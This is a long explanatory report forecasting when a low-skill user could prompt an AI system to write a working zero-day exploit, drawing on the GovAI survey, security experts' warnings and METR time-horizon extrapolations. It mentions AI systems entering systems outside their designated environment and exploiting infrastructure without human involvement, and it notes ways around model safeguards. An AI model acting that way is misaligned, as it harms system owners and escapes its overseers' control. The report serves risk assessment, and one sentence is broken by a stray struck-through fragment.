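# Forecasting when a low-skill user could prompt an AI system to produce a working zero-day exploit

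## What is being forecast

A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Until recently, only people with rare expertise could write one, and governments and software companies paid well for their work. AI systems can now find flaws and write attack code, so forecasters have begun to ask when a person without that expertise could get a working zero-day exploit by prompting an AI system. The date depends heavily on who counts as unskilled, what counts as working, and which software is the target.

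### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a public library runs a website where members can look up their own loans. The programmer made the site check that a visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the loans shown belong to that visitor. That mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw. A short program that uses it to copy other members' borrowing histories is an exploit. When the company that sells the library software learns of the mistake, it sends out an update to correct it, called a patch. The flaw is a zero-day until the company learns of it and an n-day afterwards, where n is the number of days the company has known. Libraries that never install the patch stay exposed, so attackers can still use an n-day long after the patch comes out.

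Anyone who notices the library's mistake can exploit it almost at once, but flaws in well-defended software are harder to exploit. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as distinct tasks that need different skills. A person might find a flaw that crashes a browser and have no idea how to use the crash to take control of the computer. Modern systems also confine many programs to a restricted area called a sandbox, and an attacker needs further exploits to escape it and gain higher privileges. A model could therefore be good at finding flaws and still poor at producing an exploit that an attacker could run.

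EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, began as a zero-day and became an n-day. The US National Security Agency had developed it by 2012 and used it in secret for at least five years. In early 2017 the agency warned Microsoft about it because a hacking group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the code. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May North Korean hackers used it to launch WannaCry, a worm (malicious software that spreads between computers by itself). EternalBlue was an n-day by then, but it still worked because many users had not installed the patch.

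The change from zero-day to n-day can be much more rushed than that. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes researchers racing in October 2026 to patch a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, while details leaked online and attempted exploits surged.

### Strict and loose readings

Specialists do not agree on what a zero-day is. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists three common meanings of "zero-day exploit": an exploit that appears before the product's maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows. The glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires only a "previously unknown" vulnerability and does not specify who was unaware of it. For a forecast about new danger, the useful meaning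 is the narrow one, in which the maker does not know of the flaw and there is no patch to install.

Even with that meaning, people use "zero-day" for exploits against almost any target. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* concerns plugins for WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Anyone can publish a plugin, and many get little scrutiny. By contrast, Halstead and Righetti put the price of a top-grade exploit at $1 million to $7 million among the brokers who buy exploits and resell them to governments. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the $20 is a cost and the millions are a price.

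"Working" is also a matter of degree. The current version of CVSS, the standard system for scoring vulnerabilities, grades exploit maturity. As Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains, a flaw can have no known exploit, a proof of concept that nobody has turned into a reliable attack tool, or confirmed use in real attacks. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that many exploits professionals sell on the grey market are much less reliable than the sellers first claim. OpenAI's risk scale applies a strict standard. According to *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), by the website-security firm Sucuri, a model exceeds OpenAI's "High" cyber rating if it can develop zero-day exploits "against hardened real-world systems" or carry an unfamiliar attack from a general objective to completion without a person directing each step.

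"Prompt" could mean anything from typing one request and waiting to talking with the model for days, running what it suggests and reporting back what happened. It is harder to classify the use of a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs it repeatedly and checks its results. An expert who builds a harness has done skilled work beforehand, even if nobody intervenes once the model is running. Holding a long conversation and using a harness that somebody else has published should both count as prompting, but building a harness should not, since most low-skill users could not do it.

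### Who counts as low-skill

A low-skill user is someone, from a complete beginner to a hobbyist, who could not find or exploit an unknown flaw without AI. GovAI places such people among other attackers using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 RAND sorted cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind them. GovAI classes each attacker by the most demanding operation they could mount, and adds a rough count. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full definitions of the levels.

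| Level | Resources for one operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100 to 1,000 |
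| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, years, up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The counts come from GovAI's own survey, which had 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

Only OC1 is low-skill, and it fits beginners imperfectly. RAND defines it as operations "less capable than or comparable to" those of a person with some limited professional expertise, which includes complete beginners. But the figure of one million refers to hobbyist hackers. Far more people have never tried to hack anything but could type a request into a chatbot, and that larger number would be the relevant one if AI removed the need for expertise altogether.

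The GovAI survey's median dates, 2029 and 2031, are for AI helping individual professionals (OC2) develop top-grade exploits with three months of full-time work. These professionals are not low-skill users. A hobbyist might develop such exploits later, or might develop easier ones much sooner.

### Four levels of result

The exploits users could produce vary as much as the users do, and some are much harder to produce than others. It therefore helps to split them into four levels rather than give a single date for "a zero-day exploit."

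Level 1 is a confirmed, previously unknown flaw in little-examined software. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find such a flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. Level 1 does not strictly meet the terms of the question, which requires a working exploit and not just a flaw.

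A working exploit for such a flaw is Level 2. Intruder, a security company, says it found an unknown flaw in a plugin with more than 300,000 users and exploited it automatically, "with no human in the loop". Experts at the company had paired the model with code-scanning software to keep it focused, so this example of a Level 2 exploit is only weak evidence about what a beginner could get from the same model.

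At Level 3 the target is widely used, hardened software. The best example is WordPress core, the program that every WordPress site runs, whatever its plugins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that in July 2026 researchers obtained a working exploit for it in just over ten hours of automated work, for about $25 in computing costs. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such an exploit. Kues, who described the work, said no researcher could have done it that quickly without AI. These researchers were again experts who knew what to ask for and could recognise a real result.

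Level 4 is what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, and their definition has four parts:

- It needs no action by the victim. Opening an email, clicking a link or visiting a web page all count as actions.
- It lets the attacker run code remotely.
- It gives the attacker administrator privileges or higher.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

The first condition excludes many exploits, including serious ones. An exploit that takes over any computer whose user visits a certain web page would stay at Level 3, however many people used the affected browser. EternalBlue met all four conditions. It needed no password or click, gave the attacker the highest privileges on Windows, and worked on about 400 million systems before the patch.

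Elite exploits have been scarce. According to public reporting, NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this cost very roughly $100,000 to $1 million, depending on how many people were involved. The work has since become harder, and an attacker today would probably have to chain three or four exploits to get the same effect. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI model search a Google database of zero-days that attackers had already used. It found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone, though this preliminary count surely misses some. The exploits it found came from the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies, and one individual, Orange Tsai, who has won numerous hacking competitions.

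From evidence like this Halstead and Righetti conclude that hobbyists and individual professionals had almost no chance of developing an elite exploit by themselves. I̶t̶ ̶

rests largely on the cost of skilled labour, which is far above a hobbyist's $1,000. The $25 WordPress exploit suggests that this cost can fall very fast, at least for a user who is already an expert.

### Having an exploit and using it

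Obtaining an exploit is a different event from attacking someone with it. The researchers who built the WordPress exploit harmed nobody, and other people carried out the attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, reported on 21 July that attackers were using the flaws on a mass scale, with millions of sites possibly exposed. WordPress had already issued patches, so these were n-day attacks, and the attackers did not need to discover the flaws themselves.

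Using an exploit can also be much harder than getting one. After the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, anyone could download it. Most of the other software that WannaCry needed was free, and a comparable ransomware component now sells for about $1,000. Even so, the two major worms that followed came from North Korea and Russia, although there are far more hobbyists than states. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that the remaining work was hard for amateurs, at least in the few months before most systems had the patch. They estimate that if an elite exploit were freely available online, a randomly chosen hobbyist would have about a 1% chance of building a destructive worm around it within a year, and an individual professional about 8%. Breaking into one poorly maintained website is much easier than building a worm. A model that can write the exploit may well be able to help with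 the rest of the attack, too.

The forecast is about when a low-skill user first obtains a working exploit. The damage that follows requires a separate estimate, which could be low even if the exploit arrives early.

### Skill, ability and script kiddies

Unskilled people have carried out cyberattacks for decades, so a forecast should specify what would be new. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, distinguishes what people know how to do from what they can get done. The two used to go together. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier calls this partly bravado, but the abilities they did have came from understanding the systems.

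"Script kiddies" understood little about computers or security and ran tools that others had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. In Schneier's account, AI further widens the gap between skill and ability because models can increasingly carry out attacks with minimal prompting, though skilled users still get better results.

Script kiddies needed a skilled person to choose the flaw and write the tool. By the time the tool reached them, the software's maker had usually heard of the flaw too, so they mostly used n-days. A low-skill user who could prompt a model to produce a zero-day exploit would not have to wait for anyone, and the maker would have no warning. At Level 4, the supply of exploits could increase dramatically. Halstead and Righetti point out that there are so many hobbyists that the price of elite exploits would quickly collapse if hobbyists could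 produce them.

Individuals have carried out large attacks before. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was much weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. It is now hard to establish how skilled these hackers were. Defences later improved enough to prevent individuals from carrying out such attacks, but AI might make them possible again.

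Schneier's main worry is that these people would gain a dangerous ability without professional training or a professional community around them. Doctors and engineers could also do great harm, but the years of training that give them the skill tend to instil a professional ethic too. Halstead and Righetti arrive at a similar concern from the number of potential attackers alone. With about a million hobbyist hackers in the world, they estimate a 99% chance that in any given year at least one would release a destructive worm if able to.

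## The dates forecasters have given

Forecasters have given dates for several events similar to a low-skill user's first AI-generated zero-day exploit, ranging from a few months to about seven years after the forecast. Nobody appears to have published a date for that exact event, so it matters a great deal what each forecaster was predicting and for which kind of user.

### The GovAI survey

The most careful estimate comes from a survey that GovAI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Halstead and Righetti mainly wanted to know how much more damage computer worms would do if AI made elite exploits easier to develop. They asked respondents to imagine a scenario called "Elite Exploit Uplift", in which a study finds that access to frontier AI models enables 25% of individual professional hackers to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. They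 also asked when this would happen.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people by email and paid those who took part about $700 each on average. Some were experts on cybersecurity or on AI's effects on it, chosen because they were available and easy to reach. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Everyone received a 16-page summary of the research on worms. Halstead and Righetti left their own probabilities out of it so that respondents would not anchor on them. They had tested the questions twice on a small group and reworded them, because small changes in wording can move a forecast a lot.

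Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Halstead and Righetti ran the second wave partly to refine the questions and partly to let forecasters revise their answers after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks.

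The published medians differ by a year between the executive summary and section 6.6. In the executive summary, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. In section 6.6, which describes the timing question as part of the first wave, the medians are 2032 and 2030. Neither passage explains the difference.

A one-year discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty that comes from having so few respondents. The median of eight answers is midway between the fourth and fifth, so one expert changing their answer could move it by a year or more. Halstead and Righetti defend the use of medians by arguing that individual errors tend to cancel out in a group. That helps when people err in different directions, but not when a development occurs that nobody in the group foresaw. All 21 people in the first wave answered months before the largest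 jump in exploit-writing ability to date.

The survey's dates could be too early or too late for low-skill users, who have less skill than the professionals in its scenario but might need only an easier exploit. The scenario allows three months of work, longer than RAND's several weeks for an operation at this level, which makes the event easier to reach. The 25% threshold makes it harder, because a quarter of the individual professionals is 2,500 to 25,000 people by GovAI's rough count, and the first of them would presumably succeed some time before the rest.

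In their 2026 report, Halstead and Righetti write that both median forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning too late, but they do not offer a new date. When the respondents answered, frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at turning flaws into exploits, and gave access only to selected organisations. Halstead and Righetti find it difficult to rule out that an open-weight version of such a model, without safeguards, would be enough for Elite Exploit Uplift. They do not think the event has happened, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards when they wrote. On their reading, the date depends on who can use a model as well as on what the model can do.

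### Forecasts that leave novices behind

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that AI would improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days by 2027. It limited this forecast to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own for the purpose. It expected novices to gain too, "from a low base", mainly because skilled criminals would sell them AI tools as a service. The NCSC expected novices to use these tools for opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and did not mention novices producing zero-day exploits.

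The analysts also thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to appear by 2027, and expected skilled people would need to stay involved. But they warned that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely".

People have sometimes cited this assessment with more confidence than the NCSC gave its zero-day forecast, which it rated "highly likely". An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) quotes the NCSC's "almost certainly" as 95–100% confidence, but the NCSC applied that higher grade to the much weaker prediction that AI will make cyberattacks more effective and efficient.

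A year later, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) set out a similar view for 2026 to 2028. It predicts that small criminals will buy packaged capabilities, such as phishing kits, automated reconnaissance and adapted versions of public exploits, rather than all becoming advanced hackers. Many "will not discover novel kernel bugs" (flaws in the core of an operating system). The forecast dates from May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, so later forecasts do not always give shorter timelines. However, it relies heavily on the NCSC's assessment and on company reports about what attackers had already done. Such reports are good evidence of attackers' habits, but they would be slow to reflect a new ability that few criminals could yet obtain.

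### "Six to 18 months"

Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, came closer to describing a person simply asking for an attack. She spoke on the 8 December episode of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), about what the hosts called an "AI hacking singularity". According to The Register's report of the conversation, reproduced as ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec*, she most feared that somebody would develop the ability "to prompt a model to hack any company" and get back a root prompt (a command line with full control of a computer) a week later. If that happened, she expected "a slow ramp over the six to 18 months", a figure that has been much repeated.

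Adkins was describing how quickly the ability would spread or grow if it arrived, and she did not make clear when the 18 months would start. If she was counting from the broadcast, they run from June 2026 to June 2027. The Register's reporter evidently understood her differently, writing that criminals probably would not have reliable automated attacks "for a few years to come". The same conversation can therefore support a date in 2026 or one near the end of the decade.

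Her event also need not involve a zero-day, since a model told to hack a company could use a stolen password, a badly configured server or an n-day that the company had not patched. But "any company" is a very demanding condition because it includes those with excellent defences, and a model that could reliably break into all of them within a week would probably need new exploits for some.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) describes one possible phase of development in which vulnerability research is "available to everyone" as a product that companies could build into their operations. It gives no year for this phase.

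### Warnings measured in months

By the spring of 2026, several security leaders were giving estimates in months. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at several large technology companies, gave two of the most specific at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March. CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026) reports him saying that AI was already finding flaws at an exponential rate, but that its ability to turn them into working attack code had not yet caught up. He said it would be producing sophisticated exploits on demand "maybe six months or a year from now", which means September 2026 to March 2027. He also thought models might be capable of exploits at the level of EternalBlue, which would be Level 4, within a year.

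Neither estimate specifies who the user would be. Stamos said separately that once Chinese open-weight models matched the American models of the time, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the capability of an elite vulnerability researcher. He gave no date for this, though CyberScoop describes the wait as a matter of months.

Two longer periods in the same article describe how long attackers would have the advantage, starting more or less immediately. Stamos expected "at least two to three years" of upheaval, and Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, foresaw "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Both periods could easily be misread as arrival dates.

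*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by someone who followed the early development of memory-corruption exploits in the 1990s, describes prompting for a zero-day most literally. It predicts that AI agents will drastically change exploit development "within the next few months", and that much high-impact research will consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". The prediction is about vulnerability researchers, who would know which program to choose and whether the result was real, so it fits Level 1 or 2 in expert hands better than it fits a beginner.

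After the Mythos announcement, some forecasters estimated how soon other models would match it. The newsletter mtslive, in *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, reported that Anthropic expected other AI companies to have comparable models in six to 12 months, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos by some measures. According to *The Clock Is Running*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, its chief product officer, Lee Klarich, expected comparable models to be commonplace within six months. Both estimates cover only the models' arrival, and a hobbyist would still need access to one that would help, and the ability to use it.

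The May update of Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gave organisations "a narrow three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven exploits would start to become normal. Of the warnings, this one has the numbers that most resemble a three-to-five-year forecast, but they are in months, so the window closed between August and October 2026. The prediction covers all exploits, including n-days, and attackers of every kind.

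In August, Palo Alto's researchers told reporters that the wave was beginning to arrive. Sherrod DeGrippo, who leads threat intelligence at the company's research arm, went further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that a lone attacker with frontier AI could already carry out nation-state-level operations without extensive training or experience. Taken literally, this would mean that anyone with unrestricted access to the best models could already produce a working zero-day exploit. But Palo Alto's knowledge of those models came largely from its own security testers, who are highly trained.

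The shortest and vaguest official timeline comes from *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), signed on 22 June 2026 by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." In *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, CyberScoop interpreted this as a forecast that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking capabilities within the year. The statement does not contain that forecast. It warns that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, but does not specify a type of exploit, a type of user or a date of public access.

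Two bloggers were more direct about ordinary users. In the 2026 post *A year to fix security*, jyn thought it quite likely that people would be able to point GLM 5.3-flash, an open-weight model, at live services and have it find and exploit vulnerabilities. Just about anyone with some savings could run it continuously. Of all the predictions, this is the closest to a low-skill user obtaining a Level 2 or Level 3 exploit, and its only timescale is the "year" in the post's title. Writing on Schneier on Security in July 2026, Schneier likewise expected people to share models without guardrails. He thought that having AI companies report malicious prompts to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best".

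### Forecasting platforms

There does not seem to be a large prediction market on this question. The closest forecast is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened in May 2025. In July of that year, the median forecast from 14 people was July 2028, with the middle half of the forecast between January 2027 and May 2030. The event is an AI getting into systems outside its designated environment. This would count even if nobody asked the AI to do it and it did not use a zero-day.

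The question is still useful for checking how forecasters were thinking in mid-2025. In the 2026 post, jyn cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting real-world infrastructure without human involvement. That may not meet Metaculus's detailed rules, but it is the kind of event the question describes. It came well over a year before the median date, and also before the date by which forecasters saw a one-in-four chance. GovAI's respondents also gave their dates in summer 2025.

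Newer questions have mostly been about harm. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026, and would have counted attacks that used AI for reconnaissance or phishing. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about losses from cybercrime, major harm from AI and the first government restriction on releasing a model. Cybercrime losses do not show whether a novice can write a zero-day exploit, because they could rise steeply for other reasons and such an exploit might not cause any.

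### Why the dates differ

The table omits estimates that are only about when more companies will have strong models. "Level" means the level of exploit the event would involve, regardless of who the user is.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Level | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI improves zero-day work by skilled attackers | Not specified | By 2027 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus, 14 forecasters | An AI enters systems outside its designated environment | None required | July 2028 |
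| July–August 2025 | Halstead and Righetti, superforecasters | 25% of individual professionals can develop elite exploits in three months | 4 | 2029 or 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | Halstead and Righetti, experts | Same | 4 | 2031 or 2032 |
| December 2025 | Adkins | A model hacks any company on request within a week | None required | "Six to 18 months", if it happens |
| March 2026 | Stamos | AI produces sophisticated exploits on demand | 3 | September 2026 to March 2027 |
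| March 2026 | Stamos | Models may produce an exploit like EternalBlue | 4 | By March 2027 |
| May 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | AI-driven exploits start to become normal | Any, including n-days | August to October 2026 |
| May 2026 | *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* | Small criminals gain packaged tools, mostly without new flaws | Mostly none | 2026 to 2028 |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Frontier models transform attack and defence | Not specified | "Months" |
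| 2026 | jyn | Almost anyone can have an open-weight model exploit live services | 2 or 3 | A year, going by the title |

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasters were dating different events. Stamos and the GovAI respondents both considered exploits of EternalBlue's class, but his date is two to five years earlier than theirs. He estimated when a model might be able to produce one, while they estimated when thousands of professionals would be able to do so with a model's help. Both could be right if the ability took a few years to spread from the first laboratory to a quarter of working hackers.

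The forecasts differ just as much in which attackers they cover. The same NCSC analysts issued forecasts for skilled attackers and for novices on the same day, and the two are very far apart. Quoting the forecast for skilled attackers as a date for hobbyists leaves out the hardest part of the question, which is when someone with little skill could do it.

The date of each forecast also matters, although April 2026 is not a perfect dividing line. Stamos spoke in March, before the Mythos announcement, and said that AI companies were holding thousands of AI-discovered bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. He may have known more than the survey respondents could have the previous summer. The GovAI medians and the Metaculus forecast come from a period when models rarely produced working exploits, and forecasters who saw only that record had good reason to expect a long wait.

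The short estimates also have weaknesses. Stamos, Mandia and Klarich all work for companies that sell security products, and they were urging customers to act. They gave no probabilities either, so someone who says "maybe six months or a year" could mean that this is the most likely date or only that it is early enough to worry about. The GovAI medians at least summarise the year each respondent thought likely, and the respondents had no product to promote.

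Events so far fit the shorter estimates better. The WordPress core exploit of July 2026 was a fair example of what Stamos expected at Level 3, and it came two months before his window opened, though experts did the prompting. His Level 4 estimate remains open until March 2027. None of these early results involved a low-skill user at Level 3, so they are stronger evidence against the survey's view of what models can do than against the view that beginners will have to wait a long time.

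### Where three to five years comes from

No forecaster appears to have published a three-to-five-year window for when a low-skill user could prompt an AI system to produce a working zero-day exploit. The window is best treated as an approximation of the superforecasters' median in the GovAI survey. Three to five years from the survey's first wave, in summer 2025, is mid-2028 to mid-2030. The superforecasters' median is 2029 in the executive summary, which is in the middle of that window, and 2030 in section 6.6, which is near the end. The experts' medians of 2031 and 2032 are later than the window.

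Counted from December 2026, "three to five years" means December 2029 to December 2031, about a year and a half later than the superforecasters' dates. Someone keeping to those dates would now say roughly two to four years, even before allowing for Halstead and Righetti's view that the dates look too late.

The borrowed range also comes from a survey about when professionals would develop Level 4 exploits, so the survey does not directly support using the range as a forecast for hobbyists at any level.

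## What a three-to-five-year estimate assumes

A forecaster in mid-2025 could have estimated three to five years for a low-skill user without using the GovAI survey's dates. They could have added up the delays between an expert getting an exploit from a model and a hobbyist doing the same, or extrapolated from the length of the tasks that models could complete. No forecaster appears to have published either calculation, and the inputs are illustrative, but working through both shows how much the estimate assumes.

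### Adding up the delays

The simplest version is date = F + S + A, with each term in years:

- F is the time until a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) produces the exploit in expert hands.
- S is the further delay until the user no longer needs the expert's skill.
- A is the further delay until low-skill users can reach a model that good.

Suppose the goal is a Level 3 exploit, against widely used, hardened software. Given how weak models then were at writing exploits, F might be 1.5 to 2.5 years. S might be six months to a year, while somebody turns the experts' methods into a tool anyone can run. A might be a year to 18 months, while open-weight models catch up or people find ways around the safeguards on restricted ones. The low ends of these ranges add up to three years and the high ends to five.

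F is exactly half of the total at both the low and high ends of the estimate. A forecaster who knew when experts would get such an exploit would still have had to guess the other half.

Adding S and A also assumes that work on access starts only once the tools are easy to use. Different people would probably work on the two problems at the same time, so only the longer delay would affect the date. The estimate would then be F + max(S, A), which gives 2.5 to 4 years, or roughly the start of 2028 to mid-2029. A is the longer delay at both ends of the range, so shortening S would not bring the date forward.

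Adding the figures is even less safe if each is a median, meaning that the true delay is as likely to be longer as shorter. Suppose each of the three delays independently has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting three. Each median is one year, so the medians add up to three years. But the chance that all three delays last one year is only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the median total is five years. Real delays are often skewed in this way because they can't be shorter than zero but can be very long, so adding their medians tends to give too early a date.

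Running S and A in parallel does not remove the problem. If they are independent and each has an even chance of ending within a year, the chance that both end by then is only 25%. Medians add up exactly if all the delays rise and fall together. These delays would do this to some extent, because faster AI progress would shorten F and probably A.

A better method is to draw a random value for each delay, combine the values, repeat this thousands of times and take the median of the results. Halstead and Righetti did this with the uncertain factors in their estimates of worm damage, and their 90% ranges spanned one to two orders of magnitude.

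### Extrapolating task length

A different starting point is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 software and research tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its success rate fell as tasks got longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Among frontier models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

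Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. If growth stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

t = D × log2(target length / current length)

where D is the doubling time and log2 gives the number of doublings needed. Suppose a Level 3 exploit takes an expert a 40-hour working week. Getting from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or 37 months. An exploit that takes 200 hours is 7.6 doublings away, or about 53 months. Counted from March 2025, when METR announced its results, those waits end in April 2028 and August 2029. The two lengths are guesses, but the formula agrees with Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation, which put 167-hour tasks (a month's work) in mid-2029.

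The estimate depends more on the doubling time than on the starting length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that even a tenfold error in the starting length would move the date by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The doubling time, however, multiplies the whole wait. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gave a doubling time of about four months since 2024. At that rate the waits shrink to 21 and 31 months, ending in December 2026 and October 2027. A cautious forecaster had some reason to prefer a seven-month doubling time, because Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in the faster trend.

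Most of METR's tasks were not hacking tasks. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the same method to five sets of command-line and hacking exercises. The best models could complete tasks that take a person six minutes half the time, and the task length they could complete at that rate was doubling about every five months. Peters, a software engineer, called this a rough research note. Most of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and each model had one attempt per task.

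Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, estimated about one hour from a large hacking contest held in March 2025. Much of the gap between their estimate and Peters's may come from the choice of humans, since Petrov and Volkov used the median contestant's time, while Peters, for the harder tasks, used the time of the first team in the world to finish.

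| Starting length | Doubling time | Wait for a 40-hour exploit | Wait for a 200-hour exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Kwa and colleagues, trend since 2019) | 7 months | 37 months | 53 months |
| 1 hour (METR, trend since 2024) | 4 months | 21 months | 31 months |
| 6 minutes (Peters) | 5 months | 43 months | 55 months |
| 1 hour (Petrov and Volkov), with Peters's trend | 5 months | 27 months | 38 months |

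The wait for a Level 4 exploit would be longer. If EternalBlue took one person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, the wait would be 77 months with a doubling time of seven months, or 44 months with a doubling time of four. More than one analyst probably worked on EternalBlue, which would lengthen the wait.

These waits end when a frontier model can do the work, so they cover F and perhaps some of S, but not A. Adding 12 to 18 months for access extends the wait of 37 to 53 months to about four to six years. With the four-month doubling time, the total is a little under three years to a little over four. A forecaster could therefore have reached roughly three to five years by using the slow trend without the access delay or the fast trend with it.

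### What a 50% success rate means

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, not to how long the model can work unattended. The model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again helps only with the mixed third. An attacker who would accept an exploit for any program can move on to another one, but an attacker who needs to exploit a particular program may have no way to proceed.

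The success rate an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. If a failed attempt could alert the victim, 50% may be too low. Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Requiring 80% therefore has about the same effect as making the task five times longer, which extends the wait for a 40-hour exploit from 37 months to 53.

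If an attacker loses little by failing and can easily recognise a success, a 10% success rate might be enough. On the typical curve in METR's July 2025 analysis, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Accepting a 10% success rate would therefore bring the date for a 40-hour exploit forward by about 26 months on the seven-month trend, to early 2026. This figure is very rough because the curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately (METR, 2026).

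Real targets may also be harder than test tasks. In the METR tasks, a program scores the answer, nobody works against the model, the environment rarely changes and one mistake seldom ruins the attempt. A program can often check an exploit too, by running it on a private copy of the software. But the defenders of a live target may notice an attempt or patch the flaw halfway through. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds for exploits, messiness adds a fixed delay without changing the doubling time.

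That delay could still be long. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. A gap of that size would add 37 to 47 months at seven months per doubling.

The human times also depend on who does the work. On a few of METR's own real software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are closer to the contractors' times. A job that takes 40 hours for a specialist who knows the target well might therefore count as 200 to 720 hours on METR's scale, which would mean a wait of 53 to 66 months.

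The three-to-five-year estimate also assumes that the trend will continue for tasks longer than those METR used to measure it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so even the 40-hour exploit is outside the measured range.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Three to five years depends on six assumptions.

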